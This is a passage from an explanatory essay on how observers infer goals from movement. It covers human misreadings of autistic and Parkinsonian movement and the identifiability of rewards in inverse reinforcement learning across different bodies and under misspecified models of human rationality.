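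Tickle-Degnen and Lyons point out that the practitioners were relying on a habit that works well in daily life, where an expressive face is a clue to character. Suppose that bored people keep a still face 60% of the time and interested people 10% of the time. If boredom and interest are equally likely at the start, an observer who sees a still face should be 86% sure that the person is bored. Now suppose that the person has Parkinson's and keeps a still face 90% of the time when bored and 80% when interested. The observer should then be only 53% sure, barely more than before seeing the face. An observer who doesn't know about the disease will still use the first pair of figures.

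The recent review *Stigma and social symptoms in Parkinson's disease* reports that people with Parkinson's strike others as cold, detached or cognitively impaired. Some then hide their symptoms or avoid company because they expect to be judged. An observer who already thinks they are uninterested may take this as confirmation.

### Three kinds of misattribution

A man whose arm moves in jerks reaches across a dinner table for the salt. One guest can't tell what he wants and will probably ask him. Another is sure he is about to knock over a glass and may snatch it away. A third sees that he wants the salt but thinks he is angry, and may pass the salt and then avoid talking to him.

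Some of these guests missed the man's goal, some confidently named the wrong goal, and others blamed his character or mood for something caused by his body. The experiments measured some of these errors more thoroughly than others.

| Task | Missing the goal | Confident wrong goal | Blaming character or mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming what triangles depict | Mixed with confident errors | Mixed with missed goals | No |
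| Comparing boys' arm movements | Only for two actions | No | In part |
| Judging patients' personalities | No | No | Yes |

The triangle experiments can't separate the first two errors because very different observers can get the same accuracy score. An unsure observer who always gives the right word 20 and the other three 15 scores 5 every time. A confident observer who gives one word 40 and the rest 10 scores 30 when the choice is right and −10 when it is wrong, and will also average 5 if right about three animations in eight. Non-autistic observers scored about 5.5 on autistic people's animations, so they could have been mildly unsure throughout or firmly wrong more than half the time.

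The jerk measurements suggest one way an observer could be confident but wrong. Both groups moved the triangles most jerkily for mocking and least jerkily for coaxing, but the autistic adults moved them more jerkily overall. On average, autistic adults' movements for coaxing were about as jerky as non-autistic adults' movements for surprising. Someone who judged by jerk alone, and expected everyone to move like a non-autistic person, would confuse the two. To avoid this, the observer would have to learn how jerkily each person usually moves, much as infants in the wall-jumping experiment learned what each character could do.

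Casartelli and colleagues came closest to measuring confidence. In a second experiment, 18 other men judged manner and rated how sure they were from 1 to 5. They were again less accurate with the autistic boys but not significantly less confident, although the difference came close to significance. People may therefore not fully notice when they are misreading someone. But the ratings were about manner, so they don't show how confident people are when they get a goal wrong. The men also said only whether two movements had the same manner, so a wrong answer could mean either that they took a gentle boy for a rude one or the reverse.

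Davis and Crompton cite a study which found that non-autistic people tend to view autistic people less favourably when they find them hard to read. Failing to understand what someone wants may therefore lead to disliking them. But the finding is a correlation, so people may also try less hard to understand someone they already dislike.

### Similarity, familiarity, clarity and experience

Edey and colleagues suggest that people interpret a movement by relating it to how they would move themselves. If so, an observer should be best at interpreting actors who move similarly, whichever group either of them belongs to. Schuster and colleagues tested this by comparing the jerk in each animation with the jerk in the observer's own animation of the same word.

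In Britain, similarity helped a little. Accuracy fell by about 2 points for each additional standard deviation of difference in jerk, for both autistic and non-autistic observers. In Japan, similarity made no detectable difference. The British estimate partly reflects the statistical model's starting assumption that the effect would be about as large as in an earlier study by the same group.

Even if the British estimate is right, it can explain only a small part of why non-autistic people read autistic people less well. At 2 points per standard deviation, a gap of 8.6 points would require autistic people's animations to be more than four standard deviations further from the observers' own than non-autistic people's were. But autistic and non-autistic adults in this study did not differ in average jerk. British autistic adults did vary more from one another, so some of their movements may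 have been unlike anyone else's. That would help explain why they had no advantage in reading their own group. People may also be sensitive to differences in movement other than jerk.

If familiarity explains the misreading instead, autistic people should read both kinds of movement about equally well, because most have spent their lives among non-autistic people and have had plenty of practice with both. Their equal scores in the 2016 experiment fit this. But if practice at watching were enough, they should also have read non-autistic people's animations as well as non-autistic observers did, and they averaged 5.9 while non-autistic observers averaged 8.4. Edey and colleagues propose testing familiarity more directly by studying non-autistic people who spend a lot of time with autistic people.

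Some movements may be less clear to any observer. If a boy takes as long over a rude movement as over a gentle one, observers lose a useful clue. When a separate group judged the speed of the boys' movements instead of their manner, they did reasonably well with the non-autistic boys but little better than chance with the autistic ones.

Casartelli and colleagues prefer an explanation based on similarity. In their second experiment, they told the men after each answer whether it was right, and the men did not improve over six blocks of trials. The researchers argue that if the movements were hard to read only because they looked unusual, the men should have learned to read them. But feedback would also fail if the movements contained too little information to learn from. Feedback didn't help the men read the non-autistic boys either, so its failure is weak evidence about what makes autistic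 boys harder to read.

Comparing Britain and Japan gives better evidence that clarity matters. British autistic adults were about 8 points more accurate with animations by Japanese autistic adults than with those by British autistic adults. If familiarity explained accuracy, they should have done better with the British animations. Average jerk did not differ between the two countries. The Japanese animations may have been easier to read. Schuster and colleagues suggest that Japanese autistic adults may have copied the way they thought non-autistic people would move, perhaps without realising it. But the groups may have differed in other ways, because autistic participants were recruited through clinics in Japan and through mailing lists and social media in Britain.

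The clarity of a movement only partly explains how well people read it. In *Recognition of Action Vitality Forms is Linked to Social Communication Traits*, Cuccio and Marino (2025) had autistic and neurotypical children judge the manner of actions by children from both groups. The autistic children were right 57% of the time and the neurotypical children 70%. Unclear movements should have been equally hard for both groups to judge, so the autistic children seem to have had some difficulty of their own in reading manner.

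The expert practitioners' better judgements of neuroticism suggest that experience with a group of people may help. But Tickle-Degnen and Lyons compared people who were already novices or experts, and the two groups may have differed in more than experience. Long contact is not enough by itself. *Reformulating Psychological Difficulties in People with Parkinson's Disease* reports that carers, who may see the same person every day, often misinterpret how that person feels. A carer can misread a still face for years unless the person says what they were feeling or someone explains that the disease has made the face a poor guide to their feelings.

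## When can a goal learned from one body be used by another?

A machine may avoid the misreadings that trouble human observers and still not know what a woman wants well enough to pursue her goal with its own body. This can happen even if it has an exact model of how her body works and no limit on how long it can watch her.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a family of methods that estimate a reward function from observed behaviour. A machine with a body like the woman's could copy her policy, but one with a different body needs her reward function, because it can't rely on her policy when her actions are impossible for it or have different effects. *Identifiability* is the question of whether even unlimited observations of behaviour are enough to determine the true reward function.

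This question hardly came up in the experiments on human observers. In the maze studies by Baker and colleagues, people chose among three goals, each marked by a letter, whereas an IRL method may have to choose among all possible reward functions, which assign a number to every action in every state.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

An observer learns very little about an actor's goal if the actor always takes the best action. A reward function that gives everything the same reward makes every action equally good, so it fits anything the actor does. The observer can learn more from an actor who sometimes takes worse actions, because how rarely the actor takes an action indicates how much worse it is.

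Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains unknown in this case. Their actor values reward but also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, which leads it to follow a version of the Boltzmann rule. Later rewards count for less, by a *discount factor* γ at each step. For a policy π, the reward functions that would produce it are

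R(x, a) = (1/β) log π(a | x) + v(x) − γ E[v(x′)]

where x′ is the next state and v can be any function that gives a number to each state. Each choice of v gives a reward function that predicts exactly the same behaviour.

With 100 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 500 numbers. Behaviour supplies only 400, because the five action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the fifth follows from the other four. The remaining 100 numbers are the values of v, which represent the total reward that the actor expects from each state onwards. The observer therefore can't tell how much of an action's value to the actor is immediate reward and how much is reward the actor expects later as a result.

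### Potential shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour, now known as *potential shaping*. It gives each state a number Φ(x), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(x, a, x′) = R(x, a, x′) + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

The first step adds γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀), and the second, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(x₂) − γΦ(x₁), so the γΦ(x₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel the same way along any path. In the long run the additions sum to −Φ(x₀), which depends only on where the actor started.

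Transfer can fail when the observer records a reward for each action but leaves out the outcome. Suppose a tall woman wants a jar from a high shelf. She can reach up for it, or she can use a step stool, which gives her a reward of −1 for the effort. Having the jar is worth 1 to her at every later step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so getting it is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. We then add a potential of 10 for having the jar and 0 for not having it.

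| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each step with the jar in hand | 1 | 0 |
| Reaching | 0 | 9 |
| Using the stool | −1 | 8 |
| Woman's total if she reaches | 9 | 9 |
| Woman's total if she uses the stool | 8 | 8 |
| Robot's total if it keeps reaching | 0 | 90 |
| Robot's total if it uses the stool | 8 | 8 |

With β = 1, the woman reaches 73% of the time under either reward, so watching her can't show which one is right. But the robot's arm is too short to reach the shelf. It should use the stool under the original reward, but under the shaped reward it should stand on the floor and reach for ever, because that reward is given for reaching, on the assumption that reaching gets the jar.

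### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer could rule out the shaped reward by assuming that the woman cares only about states, such as having the jar, and not about actions. Cao and colleagues show when this assumption is enough to recover the reward up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect behaviour because it raises the value of everything equally.

If each action always has the same outcome from a given state, all the states must be *linked*. Two states are linked if the actor could reach either from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. This condition fails for a man who can only walk, because each step puts his other foot forward and he can never choose which foot comes next. An observer could add a bonus c to the reward whenever his left foot is in front and subtract c/γ whenever his right foot is, and he would walk exactly as before. But a robot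 that could hop might stay on its left leg if given the same reward.

An earlier version of this result, by Justin Fu and colleagues in 2018, underlies adversarial IRL, a popular method that learns a state-only reward and keeps the shaping separate. Cao and colleagues point out that the 2018 conditions did not precisely specify what choice of actions the actor needs. For example, an actor with only one possible action reveals nothing about its goal, however well linked the states are.

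Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about transfer. They give a condition on the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another, and show that a large table filled in at random almost always meets it. They therefore blame poor transfer in practice on unstable training. But the dynamics of a real body are not random. The condition also can't be sufficient by itself, because a world where the actor can only alternate between two states meets it and still leaves the reward ambiguous in the same way as with the walking man.

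State-only rewards also leave out the effort an action takes. In the jar example, the woman's true reward includes the effort of using the stool, so it is not state-only. Cao and colleagues provide a partial safeguard, because many policies fit no state-only reward and an observer can check whether the policy it has seen fits one.

### Watching two different actors

Another solution is to watch a second actor who wants the same things as the first but has a different body. Suppose a short man also wants the jar but, like the robot, cannot reach the shelf. If he had the shaped reward, he would keep reaching. When he fetches the stool instead, the observer can rule out the shaped reward.

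In general, each actor's policy gives one expression for the reward, and the two expressions must be equal:

(1/β) log π₁(a | x) + v₁(x) − γE₁[v₁(x′)] = (1/β) log π₂(a | x) + v₂(x) − γE₂[v₂(x′)]

E₁ and E₂ are averages under the first and second actor's dynamics. There is one equation for each combination of state and action, and the unknowns are v₁ and v₂. Cao and colleagues proved that two actors are enough if their dynamics differ sufficiently, but their condition was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For n states, put the matrices

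[ I − γT₁(a), I − γT₂(a) ]

for all the actions a on top of one another. T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the tables of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state, and I is the identity matrix. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the *rank* of the whole stack, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows, is 2n − 1. There are 2n unknowns, and the one that always escapes is the constant. The jar example has two states, and for the tall woman and the short man the rank is 3, exactly what the condition requires.

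Rolland and colleagues found that the condition held in all 100 of their tests with randomly generated dynamics. It also held in a 100-square grid where the two actors differed only in how often they slipped to a neighbouring square. It can sometimes hold even when the actors have the same dynamics, as long as they discount the future differently.

Watching more actors can't reveal how much they value a part of the state that none of them can influence, such as the weather. An observer can add any reward for sunshine to the inferred goal and still predict the same behavior. This is harmless if the machine that uses the reward can't influence that part of the state either, but a machine with a different body may be able to. Suppose a tall robot has watched only people in wheelchairs, and the thermostat is too high for any of them to reach. The robot can't learn from their actions what temperature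 they like, even though it could change the temperature itself.

A helper also doesn't need to recover the reward fully if it will act under only one new set of dynamics. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward transfers to a third body exactly when watching an actor with that body would teach the observer nothing more about the reward. In a grid with wind blowing in changing directions, the reward was never identifiable, but the reward recovered from four actors with different wind patterns also led to the best behaviour under other wind patterns.

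Knowing what kinds of things the actor might care about also helps. In a model of a company's investment decisions, researchers could not determine the reward from two actors' behavior until they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales.

### A reward with its sign reversed

These results assume that the observer knows each actor's policy exactly. With limited observations, the observer can find only a reward that nearly explains what the actors did. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a reward can transfer badly even when the rank condition holds.

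Their example can be pictured as people on air mattresses in a pool that is half in the sun and half in the shade. The two states are sun and shade, and the two actions are paddling and resting. Everyone gets a reward of 1 for each time step in the sun and 0 for each one in the shade. The discount factor is 0.9.

The first person floats in a strong current. Whatever she does, she has a 75% chance of being in the shade at the next step. Since paddling makes no difference, she paddles half the time, and would do the same if she hated the sun.

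A different current gives the second person a 25% chance of being in the shade at the next step, unless he rests while in the shade, which raises the chance by a small amount δ. He likes the sun, so he has a very slight reason to paddle when he is in the shade. If δ is 0.01, he paddles about 50.2% of the time. If he hated the sun, he would paddle about 49.8% of the time. An observer would need tens of thousands of his choices to tell reliably whether he likes or hates the sun.

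Suppose the observer concludes that both people want to be in the shade. This reward is the exact opposite of the true one, but it explains the first person's behavior perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. The fit improves as δ shrinks, yet the rank condition holds for any δ above zero.

A robot with a motor now uses the reward. In the shade, it can rest and stay there or paddle to the sun, which it can't then leave. With the reversed reward, it rests in the shade about 96% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate that this loses about 4.81 on average if the robot is equally likely to start in either place. (Their formula for the third set of dynamics puts the choice in the other state, but their figures match the version described here.) A robot that starts in the sun loses nothing, so one that starts in the shade loses about 9.6, compared with the 10 that an endless stay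 in the sun is worth.

The rank condition is either met or not, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with a measure of how different the two actors' dynamics are. For each actor, there is a flat set of rewards that the observer can't tell apart, like a line or a plane in many dimensions. The true reward lies where the two sets cross. If they cross at a right angle, the observer can roughly locate the crossing even when it knows each set only approximately, but if they are nearly parallel, the crossing could be anywhere along a long stretch.

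*Principal angles* extend the idea of an angle between two lines to sets with more dimensions. The first angle between two actors' sets is always zero, because both sets include the constant that no observer can recover. The second angle, θ, determines how well the reward transfers:

loss under any new dynamics ≤ ε / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

Here ε is the largest amount by which either actor's behaviour falls short of optimal under the recovered reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound four times as large. In the pool, θ shrinks along with δ.

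They also prove that a reward learned from watching only one actor transfers approximately to dynamics close to that actor's, with closeness measured by the largest principal angle. An observer that learns from two actors should therefore watch two that are as different as possible, while a helper that learns from one person should have dynamics as similar to that person's as possible.

The bounds are too loose to give robot builders a useful guarantee. With rewards of up to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1, the bound for two actors includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, before the other constants. This bound covers the worst case, and typical results may be much better. In the researchers' simulations, two actors moved around a grid while wind blew one north and the other east. When stronger winds made the actors' dynamics differ more, the recovered reward worked better both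 in a south wind and in a windless grid where each command moved the agent in a new direction.

### Outcomes that the actor's body hides

People often care about what an action achieves, so it seems natural to let the reward depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action. This would fix the jar example, because the shaped reward would be 9 only when the jar came off the shelf, but it would also introduce another ambiguity.

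Suppose the woman grasps the jar nine times in ten. A reward of 1 for getting it and 0 for missing averages 0.9 per attempt. A reward of 0 for getting it and 9 for missing also averages 0.9, so she would behave the same way under both. A robot with a clumsier hand, which misses half the time, would average 0.5 under the first reward and 4.5 under the second. The second reward would also give it a reason to become clumsier.

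Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the actor's dynamics differ from the new body's dynamics, even in a single state, some of the rewards that perfectly explain the actor will disagree about what to do in the new body. No amount of the actor's behaviour can rule these rewards out. The disagreement can be as large as their measure allows, with one reward ranking policies in essentially the opposite order to another. The result covers the standard models of how reward leads to behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality. They prove the same for an actor and a helper with different discount factors, unless actions don't affect what happens.

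A tiny difference in dynamics can do so much damage because the hidden rewards can be enormous. An observer could add a million to the reward for missing the jar and subtract about 111,000 from the reward for getting it without changing the woman's average reward. A robot that missed slightly more often than she does would then have a very different average.

This is consistent with the more encouraging theorems, in which rewards depend only on states and actions. Skalse and Abate note that their result about dynamics no longer applies under that restriction. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also limit how large rewards can be. But the restriction must also hold for the actor's own rewards. If the woman cares about whether she gets the jar, her average reward for reaching depends on her own success rate, so it is wrong for a robot with a different success rate.

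The result also concerns the worst case among all the rewards that fit the observed behavior, and some of those are unlikely, since hardly anyone wants to miss a jar. Inverse-planning models give far-fetched goals a low prior probability, and Skalse and Abate suggest that a preference for simple rewards could help in the same way, provided the true reward is likely to be simple. If so, much of a machine's ability to carry a goal from one body to another will come from the assumptions it made about people before it started watching.

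### Choosing what to watch

An observer who can arrange the situation may learn more than one who waits for a useful difference to appear. Children do this when they put a puppet's favourite treat on the tall box to find out whether it can climb. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that a machine that could set up any dynamics would need only a small number of experiments, growing logarithmically, to learn the reward as fully as is theoretically possible.

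Real observers have fewer options. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the machine a fixed list of dynamics. In each round, the machine picks one and observes an expert acting under it. It goes through the list in order until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever dynamics it predicts will be most informative.

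The method measures information by how much the expert's behaviour would change if part of the reward were slightly different. If changing a part would not affect the behaviour, the machine can't learn that part under those dynamics, however long it watches. The method then picks the set of dynamics that could reveal the most beyond what the machine has already learned.

Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the machine's worst loss under any dynamics on the list shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. A longer list means a longer warm-up but does not slow this rate. Dynamics not on the list can add an error that never shrinks, which comes from the parts of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal.

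The tests used sets of 100 random mazes, with three goals worth different amounts. A machine that chose mazes by how informative they were from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that took the mazes in turn and used 100. The paper's claim of up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. But the mathematical guarantee applies to the version with a warm-up, which caught up only after about 60 demonstrations.

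Choosing which dynamics to learn from made no difference when all the dynamics on the list revealed the same things, but it reduced the worst loss when they varied irregularly. Under 1,000 new sets of dynamics, that loss was about 0.126 when the machine chose from the start, 0.136 when it chose after a warm-up, 0.196 when it took the dynamics in turn and 0.244 when it learned from a single set.

The machine often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The simulated expert had nothing to gain from any route, so it wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares. A person in such a maze would more likely stop or ask for help, and a machine that expected random wandering could misread either response.

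An experimenter can change what a person's reach achieves by moving a jar to a lower shelf, without having to change the person's body. Villin and colleagues suggest that a robotics laboratory could easily vary the position, weight or friction of objects. Rolland and colleagues point out that an observer could also learn from one actor whose circumstances change over time. A woman who carries shopping on Monday and has her hands free on Tuesday acts under something like two sets of dynamics.

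### Two bodies rarely share a list of states

The theorems about two actors require both to have the same states and actions, and allow only the effects of the actions to differ. Two people of different heights fit this description fairly well, but a person and a robot with a two-fingered gripper do not. Their states differ because a state includes the position of the body, and their actions differ because the robot has no ring finger to bend. The theorems therefore apply to such a pair only once someone has solved the correspondence problem between the two bodies.

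One way to make a goal usable by a different body is to define the reward by objects alone, as Lum and colleagues did with the plate. Whether a jar is on the shelf doesn't depend on who moved it. But some of what people want concerns their own bodies. If a man sits down because his legs hurt, a reward defined by the position of the chair won't capture what he wants.

The actors must also have the same reward, and in most of these theorems the reward includes effort. Using the stool lowers the tall woman's reward by 1 but might lower the reward of a man with a bad knee by 5, so their reward functions differ even though they both want the jar. A helper needs to separate how much the man wants the jar from the effort of getting it, as the naive utility calculus does, so that it can get the jar down without adopting his reluctance to climb.

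The observer also has to know the actor's dynamics and how reward leads to behaviour, including the value of β. If it relies on behaviour alone, it must see the actor in every state often enough to estimate how likely each action is. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow their idealised model, in which every action has some chance of happening. In that model, an actor who wants a jar will occasionally knock it to the floor on purpose. Few people ever do this, and without such choices the observer can't tell how strongly they prefer not to.

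An observer can sometimes detect that one of these assumptions has failed. Two actors usually provide many more equations than unknowns, so if they don't share a reward, there may be no reward that fits them both. If the observer finds no solution, it knows that an assumption is wrong, but not whether the two people want different things or only find different things hard.

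## What happens when the person is less rational than the observer assumes?

An observer can't infer what a person wants from what he does without assuming something about how his wants lead to his actions. If a man leaves home at ten past eight every morning for a bus that goes at twelve minutes past, and misses it four days in five, an observer who assumes that he does what is best for him will conclude that he wants to miss the bus. One who assumes that he is bad at judging time will conclude that he wants to catch it. Watching more mornings like these won't settle which observer is right.

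The theorems about transfer between bodies assume that the observer knows this link. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer who doesn't know it cannot learn both the link and the man's goal from his behaviour alone.

### Many ways to split the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link a *planner*. It is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, and it contains all of a person's skill, habits and biases. A planner and a reward fit the person if

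p(R) = π

They allow the observer to know the policy and the dynamics perfectly, so that it has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, very different pairs fit. For the man and his bus, they include these:

| How he chooses | What he wants |
|---|---|
| Plans to get what he wants, but misjudges the walk | To catch the bus |
| Plans to get the opposite of what he wants, and misjudges the walk | To miss the bus |
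| Does whatever is most rewarding at that moment | To leave at ten past eight |
| Does whatever is least rewarding at that moment | To leave at any other time |
| Leaves at ten past eight whatever he wants | Nothing |

Every possible reward fits some planner. Watching a second person with a different body resolved the ambiguity in the jar example, but this ambiguity remains however many situations the observer sees, because a policy already covers every situation. Whatever a helper does, including acting on its best guess, the man might have a reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible helper would.

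When too many explanations fit, people usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Since running the planner on the reward produces the man's policy, no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table consist of the policy plus a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. The pair in which he wants to miss the bus is the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so simplicity can't be used to tell the two apart.

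The sensible pair is probably longer than the last three because it has to specify his biases in detail. For example, psychologists have found that an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much that person will pay for goods, and that the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a buyer would have to include both findings. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair was the shortest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't favor the sensible pair.

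A preference for simple rewards may still help an observer that already knows how the person plans, but it fails when the observer has to infer the person's way of planning as well as their rewards.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. The mathematics applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. The efficiency principle that infants apply to circles and hands seems to be one of these assumptions.

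Assuming that a person is rational is not enough to infer their goal. That assumption rules out a man who plans to get the opposite of what he wants, but not one whose only goal is to leave at ten past eight. To rule out the second man, the observer must also assume something about rewards, such as that people care more about where they end up than when they leave.

A poker hand shows how much can depend on the choice. Alice holds a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his manner, that he holds the unlikely pair. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. An observer could tell them apart if it could see whether her thinking relied on the cards or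 on Bob's manner, but it would need to know which of her thoughts were about cards and which were about Bob.

### What the standard assumptions tolerate

Most machine observers assume that the actor plans in one of three ways. The simplest is optimal choice, in which the actor always takes a best action. The others are Boltzmann rationality and *maximum causal entropy*, the rule Cao and colleagues used, which adds a bonus for varied choices. Under maximum causal entropy, the actor may often take a worse action because it leaves more options open later.

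None of these describes people exactly. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science, so observers will have to work with models that are partly wrong. In practice, they need to know how wrong a model can be before they infer the wrong goal from it.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) answers this question for two standards of success. The weaker standard requires only that the inferred reward lead to the same best behaviour as the true reward, while the stricter one requires that it rank all possible policies in the same order.

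| The observer assumes | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None, and the ranking is unknown even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the best actions are still the likeliest | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong size of bonus |

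Suppose a woman takes the best of three routes to work 40% of the time and the other two 35% and 25% of the time, however long they are. An observer that wrongly assumes she follows the Boltzmann rule will still identify her best route, but it may misjudge how much worse the others are, or even which is second best. Those errors matter to a helper that can't use the best route and has to choose between the other two.

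The man at the bus stop fails even the weaker test, because what he does most often isn't the best way to get what he wants. Boltzmann rationality models occasional slips much better than a mistake someone makes every day.

Under every standard assumption about how the person chooses actions, the observer can infer a badly wrong reward if it has the wrong dynamics or discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically. Even a tiny error in the dynamics or the discount factor can result in a distance of about 0.5, which is very large on this scale. A wrong β doesn't cause this problem if the observer has unlimited data.

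They also prove that a slight change in the actor's behaviour can lead the observer to infer a completely different reward, as in the example of people drifting between sun and shade. These theorems describe what can go wrong in the worst case, but not how often it does.

### Small errors, large and small consequences

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether an observer with a nearly correct model of a person infers a nearly correct reward. They described the reward by a few numbers, and their observer picked the numbers under which the behaviour it saw was most likely.

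Hong and colleagues' negative result applies wherever actions vary continuously. Suppose a man sets the volume on a radio, and the observer wants to know whether he likes it loud or quiet. If he likes it quiet, he also has an odd fondness for one exact setting near the top of the dial. The range around that setting is so narrow that he hardly ever lands in it, so the observer's model still predicts his overall behaviour almost perfectly. But if the one choice the observer sees is that setting, it will conclude that he likes loud music. They prove that such a person can exist for any set of observations and any model, however small the model's error. The squared error in the inferred reward can then be more than half the largest possible.

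The construction needs a quirk at exactly the actions the observer saw. Hong and colleagues rule it out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, it means that if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further will never make vanilla more popular again. Under this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

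The model's error is how much its predictions differ from the person's choices in the situations that person actually meets. The constant c is larger when changing the reward has a clearer effect on behaviour. Halving the model's error halves the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward, so improving a model is worthwhile even if it will never be perfect.

Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails. The limit can also be very loose. If a person plans with slightly wrong dynamics, the error in the model is at most 1,000 times the error in the dynamics when there are five actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

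The researchers tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers pooled the players' games and trained one program to imitate them. They then gave the observer a series of models of the player, starting with a near-perfect one and blending in more of the imitation each time. As the model became more like the human players, the error in the inferred position shrank, and a small error in the model never led to a terrible guess.

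This is encouraging, but the series ended with the exact program that had produced the behaviour, so the observer was always moving towards a perfect model. Real observers improve their models without knowing what a perfect one would be. The program also averaged ten people into one player, and the observer had to infer only one number.

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the difference between two rewards' numbers, which doesn't show how differently the rewards lead a person to act. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its numbers greatly without changing any decision, while a tiny reward and its exact opposite have almost the same numbers but lead to opposite decisions. They also object to the assumption that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because Skalse and Abate let the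 person want almost anything, while the lander's pilot could want only to land somewhere along a line. Having a short list of plausible goals seems to protect an observer from small mistakes about how people act.

### When an unfamiliar body looks like irrationality

A person's actions look irrational to an observer when they don't fit its assumptions about how the person's body moves and how hard each movement is. If those assumptions describe the wrong body, a sensible person will appear to make mistakes. Suppose a woman has a stiff right shoulder, so she reaches for a cup on her right with her left hand nine times in ten. An observer that assumes both her arms work equally well will think she repeatedly chooses the harder reach.

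The observer could decide that she is after something on her left, or that she enjoys using her left hand. Or it could lower β and treat her as unreliable. In the ramp example, a lower β made the robot less confident in its wrong answer without correcting it. Here a lower β can't even account for what she does, because with two options the Boltzmann rule never gives the worse one a probability above 50%, and it gives 50% only when β is zero. So the value of β that best fits her reaches for cups is zero, and an observer that used it everywhere would treat all her choices as random and learn nothing about her goals from them.

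The observer can instead keep β at 1 and revise its estimate of her costs. If she chooses her left hand nine times in ten, the estimated cost of reaching with her right hand is about 2.2 units higher than with her left. Because β stays the same, her other choices remain as informative as before.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied what happens when an observer assumes the wrong β, the parameter for how rational the person is. If the person always chooses perfectly, the true reward remains among the best explanations at any β. But if the person makes one mistake, the probability of that mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as β rises, so an observer who assumes a high β may confidently rule out the true reward. They therefore advise observers who are unsure to assume a low β, although this leaves them less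 certain about the reward until they have more evidence.

It is better to measure β by asking people to pursue goals the observer already knows. In simulations, this made the inferred rewards more accurate for actors who cared too much about the near future, but not for actors who overestimated how likely good outcomes were. Those actors planned with different dynamics from the observer's. The same mismatch occurs when the observer misunderstands someone's body, so a fitted β probably won't correct for that either.

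Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people who steered through a grid with slippery controls. Fitting β to each person gave better results than setting it to 1. The same people were nearly perfect when they only had to say which of two paths was better. In simulations, the observer learned more from such comparisons than from demonstrations when people were unreliable, even if they were equally unreliable at both. Someone who has trouble controlling a movement may therefore reveal more by choosing between two options than by demonstrating one.

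### People who plan only a few steps ahead

Another remedy is to give the observer a planner that makes the kinds of mistakes people make. People often make mistakes because they don't look far enough ahead. A *bounded planner* has limited computation, so it may plan a few steps, act, and plan again from wherever it ends up.

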